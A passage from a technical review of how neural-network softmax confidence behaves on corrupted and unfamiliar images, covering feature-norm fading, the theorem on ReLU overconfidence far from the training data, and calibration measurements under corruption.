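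In the same setting, with classes labelled +1 and −1, the learned bias of the last layer is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary. It therefore reflects the class frequencies only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set, and there is no general reason why they should.

### Evenly spaced boundaries and filtering

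Pearce and colleagues had already reached a similar explanation from a different starting point. Published AUROC values for using softmax confidence to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. The AUROC would be about 0.5 if softmax confidence contained no information about whether an input is unfamiliar, as many researchers maintained. Methods designed for the task typically improved on the published values by only 0.01 to 0.05.

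Their explanation starts by splitting each logit into a product. If $h$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$, and the bias is small enough to leave out, then

$$z_k = \|h\| \, \|w_k\| \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. The feature norm $\|h\|$ is the same for every class, so it acts as an inverse temperature. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number $T$, and halving the feature norm has exactly the same effect as doubling $T$. The difference is that temperature scaling uses one $T$ for all images, while the feature norm varies from image to image. Pearce and colleagues interpret the norm as the strength of the features that distinguish the classes, and the largest cosine as how familiar their combination is.

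The equal-angle arrangement of weight vectors described earlier also gives the lowest training loss. It puts 120° between the vectors for three classes and about 96° for ten. If the features also make equal angles with all the losing classes, the MSP has a simple form:

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\, e^{-c\|h\|\left(\cos\theta + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)}},$$

where $c$ is the length of the weight vectors and $\theta$ is the angle to the winning one. Take ten classes and $c = 1$. Features that point straight along the winning vector give an MSP of 0.999 at a norm of 8 and 0.904 at a norm of 4. If the norm stays at 4 but the cosine drops from 1 to 0.7, the MSP falls further, to 0.740. Pearce and colleagues present the formula as a mental model and admit that its assumptions are strong.

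The spacing matters because MSP can flag an unfamiliar image only if the image's features land closer to a boundary between classes than those of nearly all the training images. Spacing the vectors evenly leaves the most room near the boundaries. To test this, Pearce and colleagues fixed the weight vectors in the last layer of a small network in several arrangements, some deliberately poor, and trained the remaining layers on three classes of MNIST digits. They used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images.

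Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but the AUROC for detecting clothing differed widely. It was high only when the weight vectors were evenly spaced or when the network was free to learn them. The test was small, with three runs of each arrangement, but nothing except the arrangement changed. The results suggest that accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to how a network's confidence will behave on unfamiliar ones.

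Good spacing doesn't help if unfamiliar images land far from the boundaries. Pearce and colleagues think that deep networks usually prevent this by filtering. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the pattern in its weights, and training tunes the later filters to patterns that separate the classes. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, so its features are weaker. The patterns it does contain rarely occur in the usual combinations, so its features also point in unusual directions. In ResNet-18 networks trained on five datasets, both the feature norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower for images from the other datasets.

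In a more exhaustive test, they reduced MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, trained a network on them, and fed it $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained recognisable parts of that digit. This is good evidence about the highest-confidence patterns, but it doesn't show how confident the network was about a typical random pattern. In a separate experiment, deeper networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images even after extra depth stopped improving accuracy, which fits the idea that each layer filters a little more.

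### How uneven fading would widen the spread

Fading lowers the average MSP, but for images that start out with the same logits, it spreads the values out only if some fade more than others. Pearce and colleagues' formula can illustrate this. Suppose four images in a ten-class problem all have features that point straight along the winning weight vector, with a norm of 8, and corruption changes only the norms:

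| Corruption | Feature norms | MSP values | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Moderate, all images fade equally | 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8 | 0.958, 0.958, 0.958, 0.958 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Moderate, images fade unequally | 7.2, 5.6, 4.0, 2.4 | 0.997, 0.982, 0.904, 0.615 | 0.875 | 0.154 |
| Severe, images fade unequally | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.397, 0.297, 0.213, 0.148 | 0.263 | 0.093 |

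The average norm is 4.8 in both moderate cases, but only unequal fading spreads out the confidences. It also lowers their mean because, compared with equal fading, the most faded image loses far more confidence than the least faded image gains. Unequal fading is plausible in practice, since blur might remove most of the feather detail that identifies a bird while leaving the outline of a lorry intact.

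Neither paper measured the spread of MSP. Kang and colleagues report the average distance for each test set, with error bars that show variation between training runs, not between images. Pearce and colleagues plotted the distributions of feature norms and cosines but not of MSP, and for unfamiliar images they used unrelated datasets, not corrupted images. The link between fading and a wider spread is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

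This doesn't conflict with Kang and colleagues' own prediction that outputs become *more* alike as inputs become less familiar. Their prediction is about the full list of class probabilities for each input. These lists can become more alike while the MSP values move apart, as in the earlier two-class example.

### When features overlap or grow stronger

Fading can't help if a corrupted image ends up with the same features as a clean image of another class. In an example of this overlap from Pearce and colleagues, a network trained on three types of clothing, including ankle boots, confidently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots. No score computed from the last layer's features can detect such a mistake, because both kinds of image have the same features there.

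To estimate how much overlap matters, they compared softmax confidence with a score based on how densely training images fill each region of feature space. In principle, the density score catches any unfamiliar image whose features lie away from the training images, including those in regions where softmax confidence is wrongly high. They attributed the performance gap between the two scores to those regions, which they call extrapolations, and the density score's remaining errors to overlap. Averaged over five training datasets, extrapolation lowered AUROC by 4.2 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) and overlap lowered it by 7.4.

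| Training dataset | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

The average hides a difference between datasets. Extrapolation was the larger problem on the two simplest datasets, while overlap was the larger problem on the three sets of colour photographs. The method may overstate overlap, because it counts any failure of the density estimate as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tried hard to tune that estimate, but density is difficult to estimate in a space of 512 features. Still, the figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are large enough that overlap is probably a real problem there.

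Sometimes features get stronger instead of fading. Kang and colleagues report two such cases. In the first, they altered MNIST digits to fool the network. The altered digits produced larger features than the originals, and the predictions moved away from the class frequencies. This isn't very surprising, because an attacker looks for changes that the network's weights respond to.

The second case is more troubling because nobody was attacking the network. When Kang and colleagues blurred the UTKFace faces, the features shrank and the predictions moved towards the average, as expected. When they added impulse noise, a standard ImageNet-C corruption, the features grew and the predictions moved further from the average. The network estimated higher ages for noisier faces, and they suspect this was because it had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles.

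This network predicted ages, but a classifier could fail in the same way. A corruption that removes detail would tend to weaken the features, while one that adds texture might imitate the features that distinguish a particular class. Kang and colleagues say they don't yet know which properties of a shift determine whether the drift occurs.

### Using the drift to decide when to abstain

If predictions drift towards a known default, designers should be able to choose a default that does little harm. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a network can classify an image or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns 0.

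They trained one network to predict the reward of each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −4, and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, a constant guess is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. The optimal constant solution is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, the predicted rewards moved towards those values and the network abstained more often. The same happened on three other datasets as inputs became less familiar.

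An ordinary classifier almost never abstained. Every label in its training data is a class, so its default prediction is the class frequencies, which assign no probability to abstaining. The ordinary classifier and the reward-predicting network earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

The classifier's MSP could still be used to decide when to abstain. If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, its expected reward is $c - 4(1-c) = 5c - 4$, which is positive only when $c$ is above 0.8. The ordinary classifier could therefore abstain whenever its MSP falls below 0.8. Kang and colleagues used a similar method as an upper bound for comparison. They fitted temperature scaling on labelled examples of the unfamiliar data, then applied a cut-off to the MSP. The reward-predicting network came fairly close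 to this upper bound without any such examples. The comparison doesn't include the same cut-off applied to an uncorrected MSP, which would have shown how much the drift helps an ordinary classifier.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained from scratch, and there is reason to doubt that features fade in the same way in newer models. Many transformers apply layer normalisation just before the last layer. This subtracts the mean of the $d$ features and divides by their standard deviation. Before a learned adjustment, the resulting vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ for every input. In a small vision transformer with 128 features, *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) found an average norm of 12.67 at the input to the last layer, close to $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$, and it varied by 1% between training runs. Just before normalisation,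 the average was 907 and varied by 15.5%.

A step like this largely undoes any shrinkage from earlier layers, so corruption has to lower confidence by changing the direction of the features. A change in direction may be enough, because the product of weights and features, which Kang and colleagues tracked, gets smaller when features turn away from the directions that the weights respond to, even if their length stays the same. This could be why layer normalisation made little difference in their small networks.

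CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is a clearer case. It scales every image's feature vector to length 1, so the norm can't fall. *Mint* (2025) nevertheless found that common corruptions cause "variance collapse" in CLIP, meaning that the feature vectors of different images bunch together. Its theoretical model divides the features into several parts, including a shift that grows with the severity of the corruption. As a simplified example, suppose the part that identifies the class has length 3, and the corruption adds a shift of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to 1 the class part has length 0.6, compared with 1 without the shift. If the shift favours no class, this lowers the logit margins by 40%, as a 40% drop in the norm would.

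*Mahalanobis++* (2025) provides evidence against the general claim that unfamiliar inputs produce weak features. It found that in large pretrained image models, including vision transformers, natural images from outside the ImageNet classes tended to have *larger* feature norms than ImageNet images. These were clean photographs, so the result doesn't show what noise or blur would do. A larger norm also need not mean a higher MSP if the features point in an unusual direction. The paper warns that detection methods based on the norm may need specially trained networks.

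Pretraining may also change the default that predictions drift towards. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the right answer a low probability before fine-tuning. In one version of the training data, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the right answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

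As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 0.25 for each letter, and the second model's approached 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C. The second model had therefore defaulted to the answer frequencies of the *unfamiliar* training questions, not the overall frequencies. Its MSP would level off near 0.5, twice the first model's. An experiment with open questions supports this interpretation. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. There was no such increase in a model trained on equally many "I don't know" answers that were not matched to unfamiliar questions. If fine-tuned image classifiers work the same way, the default for a corrupted photograph would depend on the mix of classes among the hardest training images.

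In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks generally go wrong outside their training data by extending straight lines indefinitely, but they accept the drift that Kang and colleagues found as a real counterexample. They limit their claim to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers. They note that a softmax output cannot grow without limit, which is true but doesn't explain why confidence should fall. The logits can still grow without limit if nothing in the network restrains them, and as the gap between them grows, the MSP approaches 1.

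## The view that networks stay confident on inputs they cannot read

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the gap between a plain ReLU network's logits almost always keeps growing far from the training data. Multiplying all the values of almost any input, meaningful or not, by a large enough number therefore brings the MSP as close to 1 as you like.

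### Why the logits keep growing

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so each logit is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with one linear formula per logit. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. The same holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

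Now follow a straight line from the all-zero input through some input $x$ and onwards. If the line left a region and later returned, the stretch in between would also have to lie in that region, because the region is convex. The line can therefore enter each region only once. There are finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that last region, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ at the scaled input $\alpha x$ is

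$$\alpha \,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and constant for class $k$ in that region. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. The first term is then positive for every rival class and grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second stays fixed. Every lead grows without limit, and the MSP approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region. It also excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Hein and colleagues consider the first condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

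Both the theorem and its condition show up in an example with a single input number and two classes. Suppose the training data lie between 1 and 3, the logit of class B is always 0, and the logit of class A is

$$z_A = 4 - 4\max(0,\, x-1) + 3\max(0,\, x-3).$$

| Input $x$ | Logit of A | Answer | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4 | A | 0.982 |
| 1 | 4 | A | 0.982 |
| 1.5 | 2 | A | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0 | Tie | 0.500 |
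| 3 | −4 | B | 0.982 |
| 6 | −7 | B | 0.9991 |
| 10 | −11 | B | 0.99998 |

Scaling up the input $x = 1$ first lowers the MSP, then changes the predicted class, and finally drives the MSP towards 1. For $x > 3$, the logit is $-1 - x$, and there are no training examples to constrain it. For $x < 1$, both logits are constant, so both classes have zero weight and the theorem doesn't apply. The MSP stays constant there instead of approaching 1.

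Temperature scaling can't fix this. Dividing the logits by 10 only means the top logit's lead must be ten times as large to produce the same MSP.

Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks approach equal probabilities far from the training data, so softmax alone does not cause the high confidence. The logits of these networks are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, one for each training example, where $d$ is the distance from the input to that example. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and a total difference in weights of at most 100 between any two classes, their theorem guarantees an MSP of at most 0.11 once the nearest training example is more than 2.64 away. They called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

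### Smoother units and normalisation

Many transformers use a smoother unit, the GELU, which the theorem doesn't cover. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to predict $x^2$ from inputs between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides of that range. A single GELU unit is nearly linear in one direction and flat in the other, but a network usually needs units facing each way to fit its data, and each group makes the output grow on its own side. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but there is no obvious reason why the logits of a GELU classifier without normalisation would behave differently.

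*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. It proves that a single layer normalisation, anywhere in the network, keeps the output, averaged over the random starting weights, within a fixed limit for every possible input. Without layer normalisation, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. The result depends on which loss-minimising weights training reaches, because no single limit covers all of them, even with layer normalisation.

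A network with bounded logits can still be highly confident. With two classes, a logit margin of 10 gives an MSP of 0.99995. In one-dimensional tests by Ziomek and colleagues, the outputs of networks with layer normalisation quickly levelled off outside the training range. A two-class classifier whose margin levelled off at 10 would keep giving an MSP of about 0.99995 on all inputs beyond that point.

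### Confidence on noise images

Hein and colleagues measured mean MSP on noise images. They made half of the images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixel values, then smoothed them and stretched the contrast back to the full range. For a harder test, they searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence ("altered noise" below).

| Training data | Clean images | Noise | Altered noise | Altered noise, after CEDA | Altered noise, after ACET |
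|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

The CIFAR-10 network had a mean MSP of 0.825 on noise images that contained no object, where 0.1 would have been appropriate. But all four networks had a lower mean on noise than on clean images, and on MNIST the mean fell by more than half. The size of the drop depends on the network and the noise, since Hendrycks and Gimpel earlier measured a mean of 0.91 for a different MNIST classifier on pure noise.

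Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods, CEDA and ACET. In CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises the highest class probability on them, which pushes the output towards equal probabilities. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) first alters each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel, to raise the confidence as far as possible, then penalises the confidence on the altered version. Both methods reduced the mean MSP on ordinary noise to its minimum, but only ACET kept it low on altered noise for all four datasets. The methods did little harm to accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the test error fell from 8.87% with ordinary training to 8.44% with ACET.

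The benefit didn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar image. ACET lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean MSP on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but on CIFAR-100 photographs it stayed at 0.764. A corrupted photograph looks more like the training images than noise does, so I wouldn't count on noise training alone to lower the network's confidence on it.

To test the theorem, they multiplied random images by increasing factors until the MSP reached 0.999. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. After ACET, it was about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST and 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but still 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

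Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images because pixel values can't exceed 1, so Hein and colleagues also ran the test with every value above 1 set to 1. With ordinary training, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had an MSP above 0.95 on every dataset. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of random pixel values become 1, so the images are mostly white with darker specks. A limited pixel range doesn't by itself prevent near-certain answers to meaningless images. *SPOOF* (2025) used a simple search to find images with almost no active pixels that classifiers label with high confidence, though such a search finds worst cases rather than typical ones.

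### Ambiguity and ignorance

A separate argument for this view is based on the loss used to train the softmax output. This loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. If half of the people who label a certain squiggle call it a 1 and half call it a 7, the loss is lowest when the network gives each digit a probability of 0.5. This ambiguity between known classes is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

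A digit classifier's training data contains nothing that resembles a photograph of a shoe, so the loss has no term for what the network should output on one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data and would shrink if the training data included shoes.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. Many functions fit the same training data about equally well but disagree on inputs unlike it, and ordinary training keeps only one of them. Suppose two equally plausible networks have margins of +10 and −10 on some unfamiliar input. Each has an MSP of 0.99995, but averaging their outputs gives each class a probability of 0.5. One network's softmax output can't reveal that disagreement. Gal and Ghahramani proposed switching off random units at test time and averaging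 the results of several runs.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on the same one-dimensional data. All five were unsure where the classes overlapped, but in a gap with no training data some were confident and others were not. In a second test, the researchers added ambiguous digits to MNIST and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing overlapped with both.

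Results on photographs were much better. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.979 for Mukhoti and colleagues' density score. Pearce and colleagues tested pre-trained networks, each fine-tuned on one of five specialised image sets, with the other four sets as unfamiliar images. The MSP had an average AUROC of 0.990. Pearce and colleagues note that Mukhoti and colleagues concentrated on data with many ambiguous examples. Networks rightly give these examples low confidence, so low confidence no longer distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that a density score also beat softmax confidence in Pearce and colleagues' experiments.

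The complaint is still common. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists versions of it published between 2016 and 2024, including several claims that softmax cannot capture epistemic uncertainty at all. Those claims are too strong, given AUROC values like these. It is still true that the training loss doesn't require low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and that the cause of a low value can't be identified from the value alone.

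*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) illustrates the second point with two inputs at which softmax entropy reached its maximum. At one, three labels were equally likely, while at the other the true label was practically certain but the model had too little data to learn this. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar input, as expected from the drift towards class frequencies, but the output didn't show whether the uncertainty came from a lack of data or an ambiguous label.

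Corrupted images are usually both ambiguous and unlike the training data. Heavy blur can make a frog hard to tell from a bird even for an ideal classifier, and blurred images also differ from the training data of a network trained only on sharp photographs.

### Distorted digits and photographs

Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, tested softmax confidence on distorted images before the standard corruption benchmarks existed. They first changed the brightness of one ImageNet photograph. The MSP was 0.879 at 0.7 times normal brightness, 0.925 at normal brightness and 0.969 at 1.3 times normal brightness. The log-odds of the winning class against all the others were 1.98, 2.51 and 3.43, rising roughly in proportion to brightness. Scaling all the logits would have a similar effect, but this is only one photograph, and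 their general argument ignores the bias terms.

They then compared softmax confidence with their own measure, which fits a bell curve to the logits of each class and scores how well a new image matches each curve. On MNIST, softmax confidence stayed high under very strong distortion. On ImageNet, their measure fell steadily as they added Gaussian noise, but softmax confidence did not. The two measures behaved similarly on ImageNet under blur and JPEG compression, and both fell as JPEG compression reduced image quality.

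They also altered every image in the ImageNet validation set to fool the network. Softmax confidence rose for only 5,795 of the 50,000 images, or about 12%, compared with 2,214 for their measure. The study is good evidence that confidence can stay high under noise, but it doesn't support the same claim for every distortion.

### Adding a class for the unfamiliar

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, found a way around the theorem. They gave the classifier one more class, for unfamiliar inputs, and computed its logit from the squares of the features:

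$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sum_i w_i h_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra logit eventually overtakes them. With a single feature $h$, suppose the largest ordinary logit is $2h$ and the extra logit is $0.1h^2 - 5$. At $h = 5$ these are 10 and −2.5, so the extra class has little effect on the probabilities. The two logits are equal at about $h = 22$, and at $h = 30$ they are 60 and 85. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network, the extra class keeps the probability of an ordinary class from approaching 1 as an input grows. For ReLU networks and almost any input, the extra class eventually becomes the most probable.

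They trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. For the test, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs also passed. The results for CIFAR-10 separate two problems that are easy to confuse:

| Method | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Realistic unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure (trains for equal probabilities on unrelated images) | 100% | 11.7% |
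| Extra class without squares | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squares | 0% | 6.0% |

Squaring the features solved the far-away problem but made no real difference on realistic images. The improvement there came from training on unrelated images. As corruption severity increased on CIFAR-10-C, calibration worsened most for networks trained in the ordinary way. Outlier Exposure did best, even though it failed the far-away test completely, so behaviour at extreme distances is evidently a poor guide to behaviour under common corruptions. The squared term also depends on large features, so it can't help when a corruption makes them shrink.

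### How far real corruptions move an image

Pearce and colleagues object that the theorem uses an odd idea of "far from the training data". Making the input numbers larger is the obvious way to create an unusual input when there are only one or two of them, but not when there are thousands of pixels, since a digit with brighter strokes is still a digit. Images, sound and text also have limited input ranges.

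Noise changes an image's direction as well as its size. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes the image vector only about 8% longer but turns it by about 22 degrees, ignoring clipping. The theorem doesn't cover how such a turn affects confidence. At extreme distances, though, changing direction made little difference. When Rashid and colleagues moved noise images by 10,000 in random directions, ordinary networks did almost as badly as when the images were simply scaled up.

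For real corruptions, the theorem mostly shows that a ReLU architecture without normalisation does not guarantee lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. If confidence does fall on blurred or noisy photographs, the cause must be the features the network learned, which may respond to blur and noise in opposite ways.

Both views allow mean MSP to drop, so a better test is to make a corruption steadily more severe until accuracy is close to chance, and then look at the MSP of each image. If outputs drift towards the class frequencies, the values should gather near 0.1 for ten equally common classes. If networks stay confident, many wrong answers should keep an MSP near 1, and the mean should level off far above the accuracy or even rise again. Measuring the feature norm as well would help explain any confident errors. Unusually long feature vectors would suggest the growth that Hein and colleagues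 describe, while vectors that match those of clean images from another class would suggest overlap with that class.

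## Does confidence fall as far as accuracy when inputs are corrupted?

Corruption usually lowers a network's mean MSP, but by less than it lowers accuracy, so the network becomes more overconfident. An ideal classifier would lose one point of confidence for every point of accuracy it lost, whereas networks in recent experiments lost from about 0.1 to about 0.6 points.

A drop in confidence means little unless the accuracy is known too. Mean MSP falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in all four of these invented cases:

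| Case | Accuracy, clean → corrupted | Mean MSP minus accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 0.95 → 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Moderate damage | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0 |
| Severe damage | 0.95 → 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Network overconfident from the start | 0.80 → 0.65 | +0.15 |

The same 15-point drop in confidence is too large in the first case, right in the second and far too small in the third. In the last case, confidence falls exactly as far as accuracy but is still 15 points too high, because it was already 15 points too high on clean images.

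### The first large measurement

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They tested both on 16 types of corruption at five intensities, or 80 corrupted versions of each test set, and compared several ways of estimating confidence, with plain MSP as the baseline.

On both datasets, accuracy fell and calibration error rose as the corruption got stronger. The results for each intensity appear as box plots, and the printed tables give quartiles over all the damaged versions together. For plain MSP they are:

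| Dataset | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |

On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, confidence differed from accuracy by about 29 percentage points or more. These quartiles combine mild and severe corruptions, so the errors at the highest severity alone would be larger.

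Calibration errors were smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the predictions had worse Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared distance between the output probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Ovadia and colleagues report a median of 0.733 on ImageNet and 0.425 on CIFAR-10. Enlarging the network by doubling its number of filters improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high corruption intensities.

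The problem also appeared outside images, in a network that predicts clicks on adverts. When a growing share of its categorical inputs was replaced with random values, the median ECE of plain MSP was 0.097.

ECE doesn't directly give the mean MSP, but it does limit it. Overconfidence over the whole test set is the average of the gaps in the individual bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. ECE is the same average with every gap counted as positive. Therefore

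$$\bigl|\,\text{mean MSP} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr| \;\le\; \text{ECE}.$$

The two sides are equal if confidence is too high in every bin or too low in every bin. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its mean MSP equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For example, an accuracy of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.29 would give a mean MSP of 0.79.

### Counting the confident answers

Ovadia and colleagues plotted how many test images had an MSP above each possible value, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with Gaussian blur at intensity 3. These counts show the spread of MSP more directly than any calibration error does.

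The slope of such a curve shows where the MSP values lie. If 9,500 of 10,000 images have an MSP above 0.5 and 6,000 have one above 0.9, then 3,500 have one between 0.5 and 0.9. The curve slopes down gradually when the values are widely spread, but stays flat until a sharp drop at the right-hand edge when nearly all of them are close to 1.

The curve even contains enough information to calculate the standard deviation. If $S(t)$ is the share of images with an MSP above $t$, then

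$$\text{mean} = \int_0^1 S(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{variance} = 2\int_0^1 t\,S(t)\,dt - \text{mean}^2.$$

Ovadia and colleagues did not make this calculation. They used the curves and plots of accuracy above each confidence level to see which methods gave many confident, correct answers. Each panel covers one corruption at one intensity, so it doesn't show how the curve changes as blur gets worse.

### Corruption compared with unfamiliar subtypes

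A network might lose confidence on corrupted images just because it makes more mistakes, whatever their cause. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested this by comparing corruption with another change that causes mistakes. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "bear" or "footwear", from some of their subtypes, then tested them on sharp, uncorrupted photographs of subtypes left out of training. The networks could still choose the correct broad label for these photographs.

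Confidence loss on corrupted images can be fairly compared with confidence loss on unseen subtypes only when accuracy falls equally. A corruption that makes half the answers wrong will lower confidence more than a new subtype that makes a tenth of them wrong. Su and colleagues therefore applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five severities, to photographs of the familiar subtypes. They then estimated each corruption's confidence loss at the point where its accuracy loss matched that of the unseen subtypes.

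Suppose unseen subtypes lower accuracy by 30 points, while a certain blur lowers it by 24 points at severity 2 and 36 at severity 3. By linear interpolation, the blur would lower accuracy by 30 points halfway between those severities. If confidence falls by 13 points at severity 2 and 22 at severity 3, the matched drop in confidence is 17.5 points.

They averaged over every corruption that could be matched this way, since picking a single one would have made the result depend on the choice. They also damaged their own test photographs instead of using the published ImageNet-C files, so the clean and corrupted sets differed only in image quality. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, in percentage points:

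| Dataset | Accuracy loss (approximate) | Confidence loss, corruption | Confidence loss, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| 17 categories of animals | 32.4 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| 26 categories of objects | 38.6 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 biological orders | 12.6 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 28.5 | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On every dataset, corruption lowered confidence more than unseen subtypes did, although both reduced accuracy by the same amount. The extra drop must come from something about damaged images, which supports the view that corruption itself lowers confidence.

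Confidence fell less than accuracy on corrupted inputs. It dropped about 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost, and the ratio was similar on all four datasets. Before corruption, the network had 91.0% accuracy and a mean MSP of 93.4% on the 25 ImageNet categories. At the matched level of corruption, these would be about 61% and 75%, so overconfidence grew from about 2 points to about 14. It reached about 22 points on unseen subtypes.

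Su and colleagues suggest that training on broad labels makes the features of all subtypes in a category similar, so the last layer receives much the same features for a new subtype as for a familiar one. This resembles the overlap that Pearce and colleagues described. In an extreme case, the network was 96.0% accurate on the three familiar subtypes of big cat but only 5.3% accurate on other big cats, where the calibration error of 0.81 implies a mean MSP of about 0.86.

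The comparison has some weak points. The iNaturalist figure comes from only three corruptions, because most of the others reduce accuracy too much even at severity 1. Su and colleagues tested only one architecture on corrupted inputs. The averages also hide differences between types of corruption, which Kalita and Singh also measured.

The contrast between unseen subtypes and corruption almost disappeared with a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. Its confidence fell by 0.52 points per point of accuracy on unseen subtypes and by 0.56 under corruption. For the network trained from scratch, the same control experiment gives a fall of 0.76 under corruption, but the main comparison gives 0.61, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

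### How the gap grows with severity

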